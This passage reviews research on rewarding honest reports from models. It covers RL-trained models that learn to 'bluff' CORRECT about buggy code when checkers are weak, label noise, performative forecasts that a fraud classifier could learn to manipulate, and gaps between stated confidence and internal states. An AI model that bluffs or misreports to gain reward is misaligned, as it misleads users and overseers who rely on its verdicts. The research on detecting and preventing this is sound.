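Tests can show that a function is wrong but not that it is right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study how this asymmetry affects a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model reads a function and answers either CORRECT, without evidence, or BUGGY, with an input meant to make it fail. A checker runs the function and a reference solution on that input and accepts it as a counterexample if the results differ.

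The reward is r for an accepted counterexample, zero for a rejected one, and b for answering CORRECT, whether or not the function is buggy. Every buggy function thus represents one whose bug the tests miss, which is the case α = 1. Bottman and Oblomkov call answering CORRECT about a buggy function a bluff.

Let v be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. On a buggy function, a bluff earns b for certain and an attempted counterexample earns vr on average. If k of the n rollouts in a group bluff and the rest attempt a counterexample, subtracting the group mean gives these expected advantages:

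- bluff: (b − vr)(n − k)/n
- attempt: (vr − b)k/n

Every group that contains both answers therefore favours bluffing when b is larger than vr. The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest if vr/b is above 1. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model with v = 0.735, this means the reward for a working counterexample has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for CORRECT.

Training on correct functions, for which CORRECT is the right answer, also makes the model more likely to say CORRECT about buggy ones. To first order, an update makes the model more honest only if vr/b exceeds 1 + κ, where v now gives more weight to functions on which the model still gives both answers, and κ measures how strongly the correct functions push the model toward saying CORRECT. For the two code models tested, 1 + κ starts at about 2.1 and falls as the model settles on the right answer for the correct functions,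 so the model can bluff more at first and then become more honest.

The success rate v also changes, because a reward for working counterexamples teaches the model to produce more of them. Bottman and Oblomkov isolate this effect with a control called the lottery, which gives a reward of r for the honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the starting v, whether or not the evidence works. The checker and the lottery give the same expected reward at first, but only the checker gives more as the model gets better at producing working counterexamples.

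This comparison used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering that it follows earns a reward of b without a proof, while answering that it doesn't requires a checkable list of everything that does follow. The table shows how often, at the end of training, the models gave the honest verdict on statements that didn't follow. A run counts as surviving if this rate is at least 60% and as collapsed if it is at most 20%.

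| Starting model | vr/b at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs two levels deep | 1.07 | both runs survive, at 94–98% | the one run survives |
| Proofs two levels deep | 0.95 | four runs survive, at 68–85% | four runs collapse |
| Proofs two levels deep | 0.93 | one of two runs survives | the one run collapses |
| Proofs three levels deep | 0.92 | three runs end at 20–47% | three runs end at 0–0.2% |

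In the checked runs at 0.95, v rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, raising the ratio above 1 before the attempts had died out. The race in the title is between this rise and the decline in attempts. Across seven conditions, including two code models and a mathematics task where the model could answer "I don't know", no run that started with the ratio above 1 collapsed.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct functions to be correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. The models are small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code result comes from a single run.

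Bottman and Oblomkov's reward is not a proper score, because the model states no probability. The reward only determines how likely a bug must be before looking for a counterexample has a higher expected reward than saying CORRECT. The threshold of 1 therefore doesn't apply to a classifier trained with the Brier score. With a fixed checker, the best probability to report under a proper score also doesn't depend on how good the model is at producing evidence.

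The incentive to bluff carries over to rewards that add a correctness bonus to a Brier score, as RLCR does. If a label matches the record with probability m and the classifier honestly reports m as its confidence, the average reward is m². Suppose the classifier knows that a function is buggy. If the tests miss 30% of such bugs, "buggy" earns 0.49 on average and "correct" earns 0.09. If they miss 60%, "correct" earns 0.36 and "buggy" earns 0.16, so the classifier learns to call the function correct even though it knows otherwise. Its reported confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated against the test results.

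A classifier that reports only the probability of correctness would also output 0.6, but a developer who knows the error rates can correct that value to zero. This is a reason to ask for the probability of a fixed event when the checker is unreliable.

### Labels from people who disagree

Sometimes a label reflects only people's judgements, with no underlying fact. Suppose 60% of a pool of annotators would call a certain comment offensive. If one annotator, picked at random, labels each comment, a proper score elicits 0.60, the share of the pool. If the label is instead the majority vote of five randomly picked annotators, the best report is 0.68, and with 101 annotators it is 0.98. All three reports are honest probabilities that the comment will be labelled offensive, but under different labelling procedures.

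Readers also can't tell from a report of 0.60 why people disagree. The comment might be ambiguous, or 40% of the annotators might have missed a reference. If the question has a factual answer, such as whether a message is a fraud, the share of annotators who choose a label can be far from the truth because annotators make the same mistakes.

Training a model to predict the share of annotators who chose each label doesn't have to make it worse at predicting the majority label. Wu and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the annotators' distribution, and it reached 76.8% accuracy on the majority label in ChaosNLI, compared with 69.9% for the model they trained toward the majority label.

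The results were weaker on MSP-Podcast, a collection of speech recordings labelled for emotion. The average distance from the annotators' distribution fell only from 0.640 to 0.544, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, but the emotion datasets have between 5 and 12. If 60% of all annotators would choose a given label, an estimate of that share from five annotators has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.05 from 100. Some of the remaining distance is therefore probably due to sampling noise in the target distributions.

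The distance that Wu and colleagues use can still favour overconfident reports when each item has so few labels. Under a proper score, however, the best report is the label's share of the whole pool.

### Reports that change the outcome

The theory of proper scores also assumes that reporting a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work kept it. Forecasts that do affect the event are called *performative*.

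Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability q that a bank will suffer a run, and worried readers withdraw their money. Let the probability of a run be 0.2 + 0.6q. The only report that matches its own consequences is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. But the expected Brier score is

−0.2 − 0.2q(1 − q),

which is −0.25 at 0.5 and −0.20 at both 0 and 1. The self-consistent report earns the lowest score of all. A forecaster does best by announcing that a run is impossible, after which one happens 20% of the time, or that it is certain, after which one happens 80% of the time. Both extremes make the outcome easier to predict, and the score rewards that.

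Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem is general. Let f(q) be the probability of the event after the report q. In Savage's representation the expected score is G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q), and its slope is

G″(q)(f(q) − q) + G′(q)f′(q).

At a self-consistent report, f(q) = q, so the first term is zero. The second is zero only if a small change in the report does not affect the event's probability, or if the curve G is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how the report influences the event, the best report is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme.

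Setting the slope of the expected Brier score to zero gives an error of q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − ½). If the probability of a run is 0.56 + 0.2q, the self-consistent report is 0.7. The report with the highest expected score is about 0.77, which makes the probability of a run 0.71. This error is moderate, but influence can be much stronger than in this example. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the report with the highest expected score was on average a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

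Changing the scoring rule helps only in a limited way. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in his model of yes/no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that, when there are two outcomes and a known limit on how much the forecast can influence them, one can choose a proper score that makes the error as small as desired.

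Their construction uses an exponential curve for G, which makes G′ small compared with G″. To keep the error below 0.02 with an influence of 0.6, the score would have to penalize a small misreport near 0.9 about 160,000 times as heavily as an equal one near 0.5. Training on such a score would do almost nothing to make a model accurate around 0.5. They prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

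Changing the training procedure is more promising. In *repeated risk minimisation*, the trainer publishes a report, observes how often the event happens, and fits the next report to those outcomes. In the first bank-run example, the reports start at 0, rise to 0.2, 0.32 and 0.39, and approach 0.5. Each update treats the outcomes as fixed, so it never rewards the forecaster for influencing them.

GRPO's group comparison can have a similar effect. Suppose the bank acts on one of several rollouts for a message and scores all of them against the result. If the reported probabilities are close together, any influence on the outcome changes all the rewards by about the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes most of that change. The incentive to influence the outcome remains if each rollout produces its own outcome.

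For the fraud classifier, the main danger is that blocking a message prevents the complaint that would label it as fraud. Suppose every fraud that reaches a customer leads to a complaint, and the bank blocks any message with a report above 0.95. If a message has a 0.99 probability of fraud, any report up to 0.95 is too low, and any report above 0.95 is too high because the bank blocks the message and no complaint follows. No report is self-consistent, meaning equal to the probability of a complaint once the bank has acted on it. Training on live outcomes would teach the classifier to report 0.95, and the bank would deliver the message.

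The bank avoids this by training on old messages that it delivered before it used the classifier. The report then means the probability of fraud if the message is delivered, which is what the bank needs to know. To keep the data current, it could later exempt a small random sample of messages from blocking and train only on those, though this would let some frauds through. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an older proposal of this kind, in which an AI system forecasts only situations that it can't influence.

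### Stated confidence and internal states

The reward depends only on the stated number and the label, so even with a perfect label it can't show how the classifier arrived at that number. The classifier might derive its 0.7 for the parcel message from an internal estimate, or it might have learned that 0.7 is a good number to write after messages about parcels. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the model.

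Before calibration training, a model's stated confidence is often only weakly related to its best internal evidence about whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence depends more on the model's commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can read both accuracy and stated confidence from a model's activations, but the two lie in almost perpendicular directions.

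Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured the gap in reasoning models. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict correctness from the hidden state just before the answer. The table compares the probe with Qwen3-14B's stated confidence.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
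| EntityQuestions (new) | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open (new) | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA (new) | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Xi and colleagues trained the probe on correctness labels, so its success shows what someone with those labels can extract from the activations. It doesn't show that the model believes what the probe predicts. If some labels are wrong, the probe learns those errors too. The probe mostly identifies which questions the model can answer. It only weakly separates right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65.

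*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines what training changes. The reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the same as RLCR's reward because 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)². Training with this reward reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 on factual questions, and accuracy rose slightly.

Training changed the model's output probabilities mainly at the confidence digit and had little effect on those in the reasoning. The geometry of the internal representations at the digit barely changed in any layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already there. This is consistent with the model having learned to report an internal estimate, but it doesn't rule out a learned habit, because a small change near the output could produce either. They also replaced hidden states directly, but they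 call those results only suggestive because they altered the state of a single token.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested what a model's trained confidence follows when its accuracy and internal certainty differ. They trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They used supervised learning with a squared-error loss, not reinforcement learning, and read the predictions from a probe instead of having the models write a number. Because they could compute the probability of every option, they could compare the predictions with both accuracy and *output consistency*, which is how concentrated a model's answers are on one option.

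On arithmetic questions close to the training data, one Qwen model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from training, they correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When the model reliably chose the same wrong option, it often predicted high accuracy. Across the models, the further the questions were from the training data, the more the predictions reflected consistency rather than accuracy.

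Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because it comes from the model's own state, and accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer who has learned which topics the model is good at. If this also holds for stated confidence, the best-calibrated reports may depend most on learned associations between topic and accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the reports would be closer to the model's own certainty but less accurate, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

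Reinforcement learning can also leave a model with internal information that its reports don't fully reflect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* studied an 8-billion-parameter forecaster trained with an RLVR-style method, where probes had a much lower ECE than the stated confidence. In 23% of the cases where removing an article strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change. The probes predicted the direction of the forecast's change in 84% of cases. This forecaster's training may not have included a proper score, so the result is only indirect evidence about training with proper scores.

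Bottman and Oblomkov found a related gap in ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the logic task. A probe fitted before training still distinguished between statements that followed and statements that didn't, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. They take this to mean that the models still represent the truth but no longer report it. The evidence is a little mixed, though, because at its original cutoff the probe agreed with the bluff for 55% to 98% of the statements that didn't follow. The internal signal had therefore moved in the same direction as the answers.

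Xi and colleagues use the internal signal as the training target by replacing the confidence in a reasoning model's responses with the probe's score and fine-tuning a model on the result. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced ECE on new datasets from 0.542 to 0.113. But they fine-tune the base version of the model, while the scores come from the reasoning version. The new model therefore learns to output a number read from another model's activations, and that number may still differ from its own internal estimate.
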